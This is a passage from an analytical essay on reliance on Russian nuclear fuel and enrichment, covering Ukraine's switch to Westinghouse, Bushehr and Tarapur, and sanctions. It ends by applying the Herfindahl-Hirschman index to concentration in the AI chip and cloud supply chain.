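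During refuelling in 2012, inspectors found damage to the grids of some Westinghouse assemblies. Energoatom blamed manufacturing defects, while Westinghouse blamed loading errors. Abdullayev, Kulish and colleagues (2013), in *Westinghouse Fuel Assemblies Performance after Operation in South-Ukraine NPP Mixed Core*, found that the Russian assemblies were stiffer and largely determined how the Westinghouse ones beside them bent, and that the grids had been damaged during loading. They proposed design changes to prevent such damage.

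In 2013, eight years after the first test assemblies arrived, Ukraine again bought all its nuclear fuel from TVEL, for $601 million.

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and in April Energoatom extended the Westinghouse contract to 2020. By then Westinghouse had redesigned its assembly with thicker grid straps, a stronger alloy and rounded edges. Operators loaded the first batch of the new design in March 2015, the first fresh Westinghouse fuel since the 2012 refuellings. Westinghouse's share of Ukraine's fuel purchases by value rose from 5% in 2015 to 29.5% in 2016 and 31% in 2017. By May 2016 the company had supplied 83 of the 163 assemblies in South Ukraine 3, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Yuzhnoukrainsk NPP intends to fully load reactor three with Westinghouse fuel*. In July 2018 that reactor became the first in Ukraine with a full Westinghouse core, thirteen years after the test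 assemblies.

Even then Ukraine did not stop buying from TVEL. In December 2018 Energoatom confirmed an agreement for Russian fuel for eight reactors from 2021 to 2025, and in July 2021 only six of Ukraine's 15 reactors were using Westinghouse fuel. Energoatom says the full-scale invasion in 2022 ended the purchases. Helmeci and Goldman say the purchases ended in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the TVEL agreement. In June 2022 Westinghouse agreed to make all of Ukraine's fuel.

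The two VVER-440s at the Rivne plant switched suppliers faster. Energoatom contracted for the licensing work in September 2020 and loaded the first batch in September 2023. Westinghouse expects Ukraine to run entirely on its fuel from 2028, about six years after Energoatom stopped buying from Russia. Some of the delay is because reactors first use up the assemblies they already have.

Hryhoriy Plachkov, who headed Ukraine's nuclear regulator from 2017 to 2021, blames politics for much of the time Ukraine took, telling Komersant Ukrainian's *Step by step* that changes of government and false stories about American fuel slowed the switch. He says the technical minimum is three to four years, because new fuel has to go through a full fuel cycle. The thirteen years at South Ukraine 3 are therefore a poor estimate of how long a determined government would need, and the other changeovers are a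 better guide.

| Reactor | Start | First batch loaded | Whole core |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Ukraine 3, VVER-1000 | Test assemblies, 2005 | 2010 | 2018 |
| Rivne 2, VVER-440 | Licensing contract, 2020 | 2023 | By 2028 |
| Kozloduy 5 in Bulgaria, VVER-1000 | Supply contract, 2022 | 2024 | Half by April 2026 |
| Temelín 1, VVER-1000 | Search for suppliers, 2018 | 2026 | Planned for 2029 |

Bulgaria probably moved quickly because Westinghouse had already proved its design in Ukraine. The table's starting points also differ, and Temelín would look faster if its count began with the supply contract, also signed in 2022.

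Ukraine now relies on Westinghouse alone. Plachkov says fuel from another maker would need a licence for every reactor and four years in the core. In spring 2026 the government approved a plant in southern Ukraine to assemble VVER-1000 fuel (Dalton, 2026, *Ukraine Approves Plans For Nuclear Fuel Assembly Production Facility*), but the plant would use Westinghouse's technology, and Ukraine has no enrichment of its own. Plachkov still prefers depending on the Americans to depending on Russia. That is a judgement about which supplier is more likely to stop deliveries, and the loss to Ukraine would be much the same whichever one stopped.

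### Is there a second source for the VVER-1200?

Westinghouse now has fuel contracts with every VVER operator in Europe outside Russia and Belarus. But Slovakia's newest reactor, Mochovce 4, is starting on Russian fuel while Westinghouse and Framatome finish licensing theirs, and Hungary does not expect its first Westinghouse delivery until 2028.

Framatome is less independent of Russia than Westinghouse. Digges (2026) reports in *Russian nuclear ties persist in the West* that Germany approved the production of VVER fuel with Russian technology in July 2026. Helmeci and Goldman had warned the year before that Framatome might need licensed Russian technology and a joint plant with TVEL to meet its contracts. A factory in Germany protects buyers if Russia stops shipments, but perhaps not if Russia withdraws the licence or withholds components. Framatome is also developing its own VVER-440 assembly,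 which was still in the design phase when World Nuclear News published *Framatome signs VVER-440 fuel agreement with EU utilities*.

The fuel designs that Westinghouse listed in April 2026 are for the VVER-440 and VVER-1000, as are the main EU-funded research projects. None of them cover the VVER-1200, the model ordered for Akkuyu, Rooppur, Paks II and Egypt's El Dabaa plant. China has a Russian licence to make its own fuel, but it probably can't sell that fuel to Rosatom's other clients without Rosatom's agreement. The VVER-1200 doesn't seem to have an independent second fuel supplier yet.

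A Western company might not have to start from nothing to make fuel for the VVER-1200. The reactor takes 163 hexagonal assemblies, like the VVER-1000, and Westinghouse has almost thirty years of experience with VVER fuel. The bigger obstacle may be demand. The company would need an operator willing to put test assemblies in a working reactor, and Rooppur's first unit is still being tested. It would also need customers, and operators with long Russian fuel contracts may not want to pay for an alternative until they need it.

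### The exposed period

A better measure of dependence on fuel combines two times. Switching time is how long the buyer needs to qualify another supplier and receive its fuel. Stock cover is how long the reactor can run on the fuel it already has. The exposed period is the gap between them:

exposed period = switching time − stock cover

If the stock lasts longer than the switch takes, the exposed period is zero.

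Suppose Rosatom stops deliveries to a VVER-1200 six months before its next refuelling, and the operator has one spare reload, enough for another year, so the stock cover is 1.5 years. If qualifying a new supplier takes 5 years, the reactor stands idle for the remaining 3.5. If a qualified supplier can deliver within one year, the new fuel arrives at least six months before the old runs out, and the exposed period is zero. Before the cutoff, the reactor supplies the same share of the country's electricity in both cases.

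The relevant date is when the first batch of new fuel is loaded, because the reactor can run on a mixed core after that. At Temelín, that date is 2026 rather than 2029. A buyer starting from Temelín's position in 2018 would need about eight years to reach that point. With enough fuel in stock for 1.5 years, it would be exposed for the other 6.5. A buyer that could match Bulgaria's two years would be exposed for six months with the same stock.

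Extra stock also shortens the exposed period, but covering a long switch takes a lot of fuel. To last five years in the example, the operator would need five spare reloads of 40 to 50 assemblies each. That is 200 to 250 assemblies, more than the reactor's whole core. ČEZ keeps strategic reserves at both its plants and is moving Temelín from 12-month to 18-month operating cycles, so each reload will last longer.

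The exposed period is a length of time, so estimating the loss also requires a price for replacement power. One Rooppur reactor, at the output Szulecki and Overland assume, would produce about 8.4 terawatt-hours a year. If replacement power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour (an invented figure), 3.5 idle years would cost Bangladesh about $1.5 billion, and it would still owe Russia the loan repayments. The loss would be smaller if Bangladesh had cheap spare power.

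None of this shows that Russia would stop deliveries. Siddi and Silvan wrote in *Russia and Kazakhstan in the Global Nuclear Sector* (2023) that nobody had yet used the uranium and fuel trade to exert political pressure.

Switching time can also change in a crisis. A regulator facing blackouts might approve new fuel sooner if a design already existed. But if Russia cut off several clients at once, they would all turn to the same few factories. Westinghouse is building a pellet plant in Sweden that should raise its capacity by 50% by 2028. Until then, a buyer with a signed contract and a licensed assembly might still have to wait.

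## When dependence has been turned into pressure

Dependence becomes leverage only when the supplier can change what the buyer does by granting supply or threatening to stop it.

### What a threat needs

A threat works only if the buyer believes it and can bear to grant the demand. The buyer should give way if

p × D > C

where p is the chance that the supplier carries out the threat, D is the buyer's loss after it has replaced what it can, and C is the cost of doing what the supplier asks. Take the earlier example of one idle reactor at Rooppur, which would cost Bangladesh about $1.5 billion over 3.5 years. If the government saw a one-in-ten chance of a cut-off, its expected loss would be $150 million, and it would make sense to grant any request that cost less. Abstaining in a vote at the United Nations might qualify. Giving Russia a naval base probably would not.

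A supplier loses almost nothing by making a threat that works, but if the buyer refuses, it has to back down or carry out the threat. Carrying it out means losing the sale and perhaps other customers, who will start looking for alternatives. The buyer may also retaliate. Bangladesh, for example, could stop repaying its $11.4 billion loan. Unless the supplier would gain more than it would lose by carrying out the threat, a well-informed buyer has little reason to believe it.

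Hirschman made most of this argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He described two ways that trade strengthens a state. Through the supply effect, imports provide goods the state needs for war. Through the influence effect, a partner that gains from trade will make concessions to avoid losing it. His main case was Germany in the 1930s, which took more than half of Bulgaria's exports while Bulgaria supplied only a per cent or two of Germany's imports. Hirschman also saw that the larger state might never have to threaten anyone, because industries that depend on the trade will press their own government to stay friendly. The economist Barry Eichengreen writes that the book received little attention when it was published and has come back into use only with the recent revival of geoeconomics.

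Hirschman describes influence between two countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes influence that states gain through networks. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to route their business through a few hubs because it is cheaper. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor the traffic (the panopticon effect) or block it (the chokepoint effect).

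A state that holds a network hub can use it to pressure other countries only if it has laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies running the hub. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies could monitor and block financial messaging traffic. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic but had no domestic institutions for requiring companies to cut other countries off.

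Rosatom's power over its clients is mostly the kind Hirschman described. The operator of a VVER-1200 relies on one seller of fuel, and no network is involved. Enriched uranium has several sellers, and Farrell and Newman say their theory probably does not cover goods with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure.

### Deliveries since 2022

*Nuclear energy and international relations* (Siddi and Silvan, 2024), the best-known study of the question, concludes that Russia has not weaponised its nuclear exports, even against countries that imposed sweeping sanctions on it. In early 2023 Rosatom flew fuel to Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic and publicised the flights to show that it was reliable. The Akkuyu project also survived the crisis that followed Turkey's downing of a Russian bomber in 2015, even though Moscow banned Turkish fruit and stopped charter holidays to Turkey.

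In April 2022 Russia stopped gas deliveries to Bulgaria, which had refused to pay in roubles, and in May it stopped deliveries to Finland. Both countries went on receiving Russian nuclear fuel during the dispute.

The first reason Siddi and Silvan give for Moscow's restraint is reputation. Refusing one client would undermine Rosatom with all the others, and Rosatom wants to earn half its revenue abroad, where projects have been more profitable than at home (an expected return of 6.1% against 2.3%). OSW's *Russia continues to export uranium to the United States* (2025) also ties this restraint to Moscow's bids for new reactor contracts. The restraint could weaken if orders stay scarce, because Rosatom would have less to lose by alarming potential customers. According to CSIS, only Uzbekistan has signed a new construction contract with Rosatom since the full-scale war began.

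Siddi and Silvan also point out that world enrichment capacity exceeds demand by about 20%. A single country that lost Russian supply could probably buy enrichment elsewhere. The spare capacity would help less if Russia cut off many countries at once. If demand is 100 units, capacity is 120, and Rosatom's 43% share is about 52. The remaining 68 units would cover only about two thirds of demand, and China, which has 12% of world capacity, might not sell freely.

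The third reason is that operators usually keep enough fuel assemblies to run for at least a year. That would be plenty for an operator with a qualified second supplier, but it helps the owner of a VVER-1200 much less, because finding another fuel maker might take five years or more. Siddi and Silvan treat Paks II as the exception on fuel for this reason.

They also argue that Moscow would gain little from such pressure. Rosatom brings in only 0.6% of Russia's federal budget, so nuclear exports are a small part of any confrontation. Enrichment is also a small part of the price of electricity, so charging more for it would not hurt a client much. The 2022 gas cut-off raised the price of the gas Russia still sold, which partly offset the lost volumes, but a nuclear fuel cut-off would bring no such compensation.

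None of this rules out quiet pressure. If a threat succeeds, the supplier never has to carry it out, and outsiders may never hear of it. There would be no cut-offs if Russia had no leverage, or if it had so much that clients always gave way. Looking for concessions is the way to tell which is the case.

### Influence without a cut-off

Hartmut Winkler, a physicist at the University of Johannesburg, told DW's *Beyond oil and gas* (2026) that countries where Russia is building reactors give Russia diplomatic leeway because they depend on it for part of their electricity supply. He said they tend to abstain at the United Nations or at least avoid positions hostile to Russia. Bangladesh and China abstained in March 2022 when the General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. In April, Egypt and Bangladesh abstained on suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council, and China voted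 against it.

The votes are weak evidence that dependence on Rosatom changes how countries vote. Thirty-five countries abstained in March, and about thirty of them had no Russian reactor working or under construction. Egypt, Turkey and Hungary, which each have one of Rosatom's largest projects, all voted to demand Russia's withdrawal. Bangladesh abstained, but later that month it voted for a resolution on the humanitarian consequences of Russia's aggression. China and India also abstained, but they have other reasons to avoid offending Moscow, and Russian reactors supply little of their power. A proper test would compare each country's votes before and after it signed with Rosatom.

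*Weaponized Rosatom*, by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, makes a more serious accusation. It describes how Rosatom's project company at Akkuyu suspended the Turkish builder İçtaş in July 2022 and gave the work to a firm owned by Russian companies. Daily concrete production fell from as much as 3,000 cubic metres to between 200 and 300, and 7,000 to 10,000 workers lost their jobs. Analysts cited by The Insider believed Rosatom was trying to force Turkish companies to buy 49% of the project and share the cost. After President Erdoğan met Putin in Sochi, the project company signed again with İçtaş but reportedly kept it out of the first unit.

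If the analysts are right, Rosatom used its control of a site as a threat. But it wanted money, as any owner might in a dispute with a contractor and its backers, and didn't get it because no Turkish company bought the stake. The Insider also quotes Andrei Ozharovsky, a Russian nuclear physicist critical of Rosatom, who accepts that a plant abroad gives some influence but knows of no case where it was decisive. He argues that foreign governments own their plants, except at Akkuyu, and can find other fuel if they have the political will.

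Debt may give Russia a less visible way to apply pressure. Russia is lending Egypt $25 billion for its El Dabaa plant, 85% of the cost, at 3% over 22 years. Once Egypt has drawn the full loan, interest alone would be about $750 million a year. Siddi and Silvan report that critics fear Egypt could fail to repay and have to make concessions elsewhere. Russia could grant relief as a favour without threatening the plant, and it has already eased Bangladesh's terms. But a large debtor also has some power over its lender, particularly if the lender's budget is strained, so it isn't obvious which side would have the advantage in such a negotiation.

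### Bushehr, 2007

Bushehr, Iran's first nuclear power plant, casts doubt on Siddi and Silvan's earlier claim that nobody had yet used the uranium and fuel trade for political pressure. Russia was completing the plant under a contract from the 1990s. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia delivers fuel for the Bushehr plant in Iran* (2008), the Novosibirsk factory had the fuel ready to ship in April 2005. Russia sent the first load two years and eight months later, on 16 December 2007.

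Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz in defiance of the UN Security Council, which passed a resolution on 23 December 2006 giving it 60 days to stop. The resolution did not cover the Bushehr reactor. Russia had agreed to deliver Bushehr's fuel six months before the reactor's planned start-up in September 2007. In March, when the fuel was due, Russian officials said they were withholding it because Iran hadn't paid.

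The New York Times then published a different account, which Arms Control Wonk's *Russia, Iran deny uranium ultimatum story* reproduces in part. Anonymous European, American and Iranian officials told the paper that Igor Ivanov, secretary of Russia's Security Council, had given Iran's deputy nuclear negotiator an ultimatum in Moscow: Iran would get the fuel only after it froze enrichment. European officials also said that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had told them in February that the delay was a political decision and that Russia would publicly blame it on money.

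Both governments denied the reported ultimatum. The negotiator, Ali Hosseini Tash, said on Iranian state radio that Russia had insisted Bushehr was not linked to the standoff, according to RFE/RL's *Iran, Russia Deny Ultimatum Report* (2007). The denials don't settle much, since Russia wanted Bushehr kept out of sanctions and Iran would not have wanted to appear to yield. A senior American official told the Times that Washington did not know what mix of commercial and political motives was at work. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Ultimatum on Bushehr fuel* (2007), a post on a specialist site, judged that Ivanov had more likely explained the reasons for the delay than issued a strongly worded threat.

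The dispute over money was real. According to World Nuclear News' *Financial problems contribute to Bushehr delays*, Iran paid less than a quarter of the January bill and nothing in February. The Russian builder said it had already lent Iran $140 million to cover late payments. IRNA (2007), the Iranian state news agency, reported that Iran's atomic energy organisation maintained it had paid on schedule and had sent the remaining $12.7 million early, on 1 March. Safety equipment from other countries was also late.

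But money doesn't explain the timing very well. The builder announced in late March that Iranian payments had resumed, yet Russia kept the fuel for almost nine more months. Russia wasn't waiting for the plant to be ready either, because Bushehr did not supply electricity until September 2011. The shipments began two weeks after American intelligence agencies publicly concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, a finding that made delivery easier to defend. Politics probably decided at least when the fuel left.

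If Russia was using the fuel to stop Iran's enrichment, it failed. When the first load arrived, Russia's foreign ministry urged Iran to stop enriching because it no longer needed to, and a senior Iranian official replied that it would not stop under any circumstances, according to a news report that Global Policy Forum reproduces. Iran received all 82 tonnes by the end of January 2008. Going without the fuel would have done Iran little harm because its reactor was unfinished, while giving up enrichment would have meant abandoning a programme it regarded as a national right. The delay may even have hardened Iran's position by strengthening the case for making its own fuel.

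Russia may have had Washington in mind more than Tehran. Russia and the United States were negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement in early 2007, and the United States had long pressed suppliers to stay away from Iran. In the 1990s it got China to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it got Ukraine to leave the Bushehr project. Podvig (2007), an analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, recalled both cases in arguing that fuel guarantees fail if they lapse whenever a client's compliance is in dispute. Ukraine had been due to supply the turbine but withdrew in 1998, the year it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that opened the way to Westinghouse fuel. American pressure worked on Ukraine because Washington offered something worth more than the turbine contract.

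### The 2024 restriction on uranium for the United States

Since 2022, Russia has used state power over nuclear exports most clearly against the United States. American operators bought 27% of their enrichment from Russia in 2023, more than from any other foreign supplier, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia places 'tit-for-tat' ban on US uranium exports* (2024). On 15 November 2024, three months after an American ban on Russian uranium took effect, the Russian government announced a ban on exporting enriched uranium to the United States or to companies registered there. The federal export control agency could still license individual deliveries.

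Centrus, an American company that resells Russian enriched uranium to utilities, was the most directly affected. Tenex, the Rosatom subsidiary that supplies it, reported that its general export licence was no longer valid and that it needed a separate one for every shipment. Centrus warned investors that it might be unable to meet its obligations to customers if Tenex did not get the licences.

Tenex obtained a licence and made at least some deliveries in the first quarter of 2025, according to OSW. In October 2025 the Russian government extended its export ban until 31 December 2027, according to Centrus Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2026). American law allows waivers for Russian imports until the same day, so the exceptions to both bans will now end together.

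The decree came with no clear demand. The Russian government described it as an answer to the American law, Rosatom called it an expected "tit-for-tat response", and neither named a condition for lifting it. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said that exceptions would follow Russia's interests. The measure therefore looks like retaliation, and a mild kind, because Russia kept selling. But it let Moscow stop any single shipment without a new decree. American utilities that relied on Tenex had to allow for that when planning purchases, which probably made Russian uranium less attractive.

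OSW interprets the continued sales as an inducement. In May 2025, during talks with Washington, Putin told Russian business leaders that the United States was still importing Russian nuclear fuel for its own convenience. A week later, Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, offered to cooperate on uranium exports. A supplier can use an offer to sell as leverage, as well as a refusal. But American restrictions on Russian uranium remained in force, and there is no evidence that the offer won a concession.

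Russia had money at stake too. Likhachev said that about 20% of Rosatom's foreign earnings came from countries Russia calls unfriendly, which on revenue of around $18 billion would be about $3.6 billion a year. Some of the lost American business went to China. Chinese imports of Russian enriched uranium reached a record in 2024, while China, which had sold none to the United States between 2020 and 2022, became a large supplier to it. OSW suspects that Russian deliveries allowed China to export its own production. If so, the trade weakened the effect of both bans, and neither government could do the other much harm because uranium that one buyer gives up can go to a second buyer, who can then sell an equal amount to the first.

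### Clients as a shield

Dependence has probably helped Russia most by discouraging its clients' governments from sanctioning Rosatom. A government that would be hurt by sanctions on its supplier will oppose them or seek an exemption, even if Moscow makes no threat or request.

After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States banned Russian oil and gas but not uranium. The law firm Morgan Lewis (*Congress passes legislation to ban imports of Russian uranium*, 2024) attributes that decision at least partly to the American nuclear industry's reliance on Russian supply. Siddi and Silvan's explanation is that Rosatom brings the Russian state so little money that sanctions would barely have affected the war. Both could be true, and governments tend to put off sanctions that would hurt their own industries and have little effect on the target. Congress banned Russian uranium about two years later,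 but allowed waivers until 2028 to give utilities time to find other suppliers.

Hungary acted more deliberately. In January 2023 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said that Hungary would block any EU sanctions on Russia's nuclear sector, which it could do because EU sanctions need every member's agreement. In June 2024 Hungary obtained what CSIS reports as a "full and general exemption" for Paks II in the EU's fourteenth sanctions package, in return for dropping its opposition to restrictions on Russian liquefied gas. Companies supplying the project practically no longer needed to ask their own governments for licences.

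In that bargain, Hungary had leverage over the rest of the EU because it held a veto. Rosatom was the main beneficiary. It is harder to say whether the Paks contract caused Hungary's behaviour, because Orbán was on good terms with Moscow anyway. Hirschman's point about lobbying explains that behaviour at least as well as any threat would. A government that has committed billions to a Russian plant has its own interest in keeping Russia's nuclear industry free of sanctions, whatever it thinks of the Kremlin. The American utilities had a similar interest without any sympathy for Moscow.

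### Two billion dollars for Akkuyu

For clients outside the EU, pressure has more often come from the West. CSIS reports that the American bank JP Morgan froze $2 billion earmarked for building Akkuyu. The plant is in Turkey and owned by a Russian company, but the money was subject to American law. Turkey had to plead with Washington, stressing the plant's importance to its energy security, and in autumn 2025 the United States granted the project an exemption. Russia welcomed the exemption as a special corridor for payments.

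This is very close to what Farrell and Newman describe. The United States sells Turkey none of Akkuyu's reactors or fuel, so Turkey did not depend on it for the plant in the usual sense. Washington had power because a large international payment had passed through an American bank. A longer freeze would have hurt Turkey, a NATO ally with a nearly finished plant, as well as Russia. That may be why the American government relented. If so, the shield worked here too, but more slowly.

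Bangladesh came under the same kind of pressure. In late 2022 it refused port entry to a Russian ship carrying materials for Rooppur because of Western sanctions, and the following spring it barred nearly 70 Russian vessels from its waters. Siddi and Silvan list Bangladesh's relationship with Rosatom among the most one-sided, yet the government chose to inconvenience Russia at Rooppur itself. Bangladesh sells much of its clothing to Western countries, and presumably it judged that a quarrel with them would do it more harm. Rosatom did not retaliate by stopping work.

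### When Washington held the enrichment plants

The United States once had a stronger position in nuclear fuel than Russia has now. In the 1960s private companies, mainly Westinghouse and General Electric, sold American reactors abroad. These reactors needed enriched uranium, which came from three plants that the government's Atomic Energy Commission owned in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio. Britain and France had only small enrichment plants, built for weapons. In practice, any utility outside the communist countries that needed enriched uranium had to get it from the United States, whoever had built its reactor.

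The United States did get concessions from countries that depended on it for nuclear supplies. Its supply agreements required buyers to accept inspections, and buyers generally needed American consent before reprocessing spent fuel, a step that separates plutonium. In 1975 South Korea was planning to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States objected and made clear that financing for South Korea's second power reactor, a Westinghouse design, was at risk, along with the wider relationship between the two countries. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976. It had a great deal to lose, including the protection of American troops, and it was giving up a plant that had not yet been built.

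The monopoly began to fail because utilities ordered so many reactors in the early 1970s that the Commission ran out of capacity to sell. In 1973 it began requiring customers to commit themselves years in advance, and in mid-1974 it stopped accepting new orders and told some foreign customers that their contracts were only conditional. Expansion was held up because the Nixon and Ford administrations wanted private companies to build the next plant. Washington was not demanding anything from these customers, but they learned that a reliable supplier could run out of capacity.

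Accounts of the period often treat 1974 as the moment that drove clients elsewhere. The dates don't support this for the three main alternatives.

| Alternative supplier | Decision | First supply |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco (Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany) | Treaty of Almelo, 1970 | Late 1970s |
| Soviet Union | First contract with France, 1971 | 1973 |
| Eurodif (France with other European states, later also Iran) | Company founded in 1973 | 1979 |

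The founders of the new enrichment suppliers were reacting to the US monopoly itself and to the prospect of a growing market, and France in particular wanted a fuel supply that Washington could not control. The closed US order book probably helped the new suppliers by sending them customers and making it easier to justify large plants that had yet to produce anything. By the time those plants opened, reactor orders had collapsed and the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed.

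Brazil fits the usual story better. It had bought its first reactor from Westinghouse, and the Commission then made the fuel supply for its next two reactors conditional. In June 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Brazil wanted the technology in any case, but doubts about American fuel gave it a strong argument for getting it. The United States therefore lost a customer and some of its control over the spread of enrichment, which was the purpose the monopoly had served.

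### Tarapur

India is a case where Washington did attach a demand. General Electric built two small reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, which started commercial operation in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply their enriched uranium for 30 years, and India was to fuel them only with that uranium.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied. The United States kept sending fuel to Tarapur for a time, but in 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The act barred such exports to countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not recognise as nuclear weapon states, unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. India refused. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected two licences for Tarapur fuel, President Carter overruled it, and the Senate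 upheld Carter by 48 votes to 46. Two years later President Reagan and Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

China took over from France as Tarapur's fuel supplier in the 1990s, and Russia sent fuel in 2001. India never accepted inspection of all its nuclear facilities, and in 2008 the United States itself persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the rule requiring this. The American threat to cut off fuel had been credible, since Congress had written it into law. But Tarapur's capacity was only about 400 megawatts, other states could make its fuel, and the demand affected a weapons programme that India would not give up for any amount of electricity. Siddi and Silvan's claim that nobody has used fuel for political pressure is therefore wrong about the United States, whatever one concludes about Russia.

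Breaking a 30-year promise also harmed the United States beyond its dealings with one client. Indian officials argued for years afterwards that American supply was unreliable, and other governments that wanted to enrich uranium themselves could cite the same example.

The American enrichment business also shrank for other reasons. Siddi and Silvan note that Russian centrifuges used much less electricity than the American plants, and from 1993 the United States bought reactor fuel made from Soviet warhead uranium that its own industry couldn't compete with. The government privatised its enrichment corporation in July 1998. The company, now called Centrus, was waiting in November 2024 to hear whether Moscow would license its next shipment.

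## Who controls each stage of AI computing

A stage of a supply chain is concentrated when a few sellers make most of the sales. Vertical integration depends on how many successive stages one owner controls. Integrated oil companies, for example, can each own wells, refineries and filling stations and still compete with one another at every stage. In the AI chain, by contrast, most stages have different owners, but several have only one important seller.

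### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Ten firms with 10% each give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more, so one firm with 50% adds 2,500 while five firms with 10% each add 500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

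The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is partly named after Albert Hirschman, whose 1945 book used a version of it to measure how much a country relied on a few trading partners.

Akimitsu calculates the index for much of the AI chain in a preprint, mostly from 2025 market data. The results are minimums because the calculation squares only the shares of firms named in its sources. Some of these results can be checked against newer market data.

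### What each stage would take to enter

Three companies sell 74% of chip-design software, and Akimitsu's index for this stage is 2,030. Shares of 31% for Synopsys, 30% for Cadence and 13% for Siemens EDA give exactly that number. Synopsys and Cadence are American, as was Siemens EDA until the German group Siemens bought it in 2017. A rival would need programs that chip factories have tested against their own manufacturing processes. No newcomer has displaced Synopsys and Cadence at the leading edge since they were founded in the 1980s, so entry would probably take many years.

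ASML's monopoly in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography gives that stage the maximum index of 10,000. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with the technology in 2019. A rival could learn from ASML and move faster, but it would still need its own light source and mirrors, and a chipmaker willing to test the machine. The EUV monopoly covers only the best method of making advanced chips, since older lithography machines can print some of them at a higher cost.

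For chip manufacturing, Akimitsu gives no index, only Taiwan's 92% share of leading-edge production. That figure comes from a 2021 source, which predates TSMC's first advanced plant in the United States. Newer figures cover all contract chipmaking, on both old and new processes. TSMC had a record 72.5% of this market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These three shares give an index of at least 5,320.

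Even TSMC takes years to bring a new advanced plant into production. It announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. A newcomer would also have to develop the manufacturing process, and Samsung's small market share suggests that winning customers is hard even for a company that has one.

The market for high-bandwidth memory has changed faster. Akimitsu's index of 4,174 comes from the last quarter of 2025, when SK hynix had 57% of revenue, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. By the second quarter of 2026 the shares were 50%, 33% and 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the index was about 3,913. Samsung's share had been 15% a year earlier. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter,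 with $8.7 billion in revenue against $7.6 billion. The estimate is based on Korean export statistics, so the final figures may differ.

Samsung could catch up quickly because it already made memory in huge quantities. A company without memory plants would have to build them first. Both leaders are South Korean, and Micron is American.

TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging. Akimitsu's figure of 8,100 is 90 squared, which counts only TSMC's share. It would be 8,200 if one company did all the rest. Intel, Samsung and specialist packaging companies have their own methods, but chip designers plan an accelerator around a particular method. An established packager could probably take on a new chip design in a year or two, but would need longer if it first had to build a plant.

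Nvidia sells about 86% of AI accelerators, which puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 7,396 or more. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) gives 88%, a figure from a 2024 report. Such estimates often count only chips that companies sell and leave out those that Google and others make for their own data centres. If, hypothetically, these in-house chips were a quarter of all accelerators and Nvidia had 86% of the rest, its share of the total would be about 65%, and its contribution to the index would fall to about 4,160.

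A rival to Nvidia needs a good chip design, software that developers will use, and places in the queues for TSMC's factories and for memory. Google designed and deployed its first accelerator in 15 months, but it wrote its own software and was its own customer.

Cloud computing is the least concentrated of these stages. Akimitsu's figure of 1,410 is the sum of the squared market shares of Amazon (29%), Microsoft (20%) and Google (13%), taken from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). A year later, Synergy put the shares at 26%, 19% and 16%, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). These shares lower the sum to 1,293, and adding the next six companies raises it to about 1,350.

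A new cloud company can grow quickly if it can get chips. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to one of the world's top ten cloud companies in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Electricity may slow the next entrants, because getting permission to connect a new generator to the grid in the United States typically takes about five years, Akimitsu reports.

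### The comparison with uranium enrichment

Rosatom has about 43% of the world's enrichment capacity, Urenco 32%, and Orano and CNNC about 12% each. The index is therefore

43² + 32² + 12² + 12² = 1,849 + 1,024 + 144 + 144 = 3,161

which is equivalent to about three equal firms. High-bandwidth memory, contract chipmaking, accelerators, packaging and EUV lithography are all more concentrated than that. CNNC mainly supplies China, so other countries really choose among three enrichers. Counting only those three, the index is about 3,990, close to the figure for high-bandwidth memory.

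Rosatom's clients are more exposed in fuel assemblies than in enrichment. Operators of the VVER-1200 seem to have only one supplier of fuel assemblies, so the concentration index for that fuel is 10,000, the same as for EUV machines. No stage of the AI chain is more concentrated than this, but several come close.

A government worried about a political cut-off also needs to know how many states the suppliers answer to. The last column of this table applies the same formula to the combined share of each country's suppliers.

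| Stage | Leading firms | Index by firm | Index by home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States) | 2,030 | About 3,900 |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | At least 5,320 | At least 5,320 |
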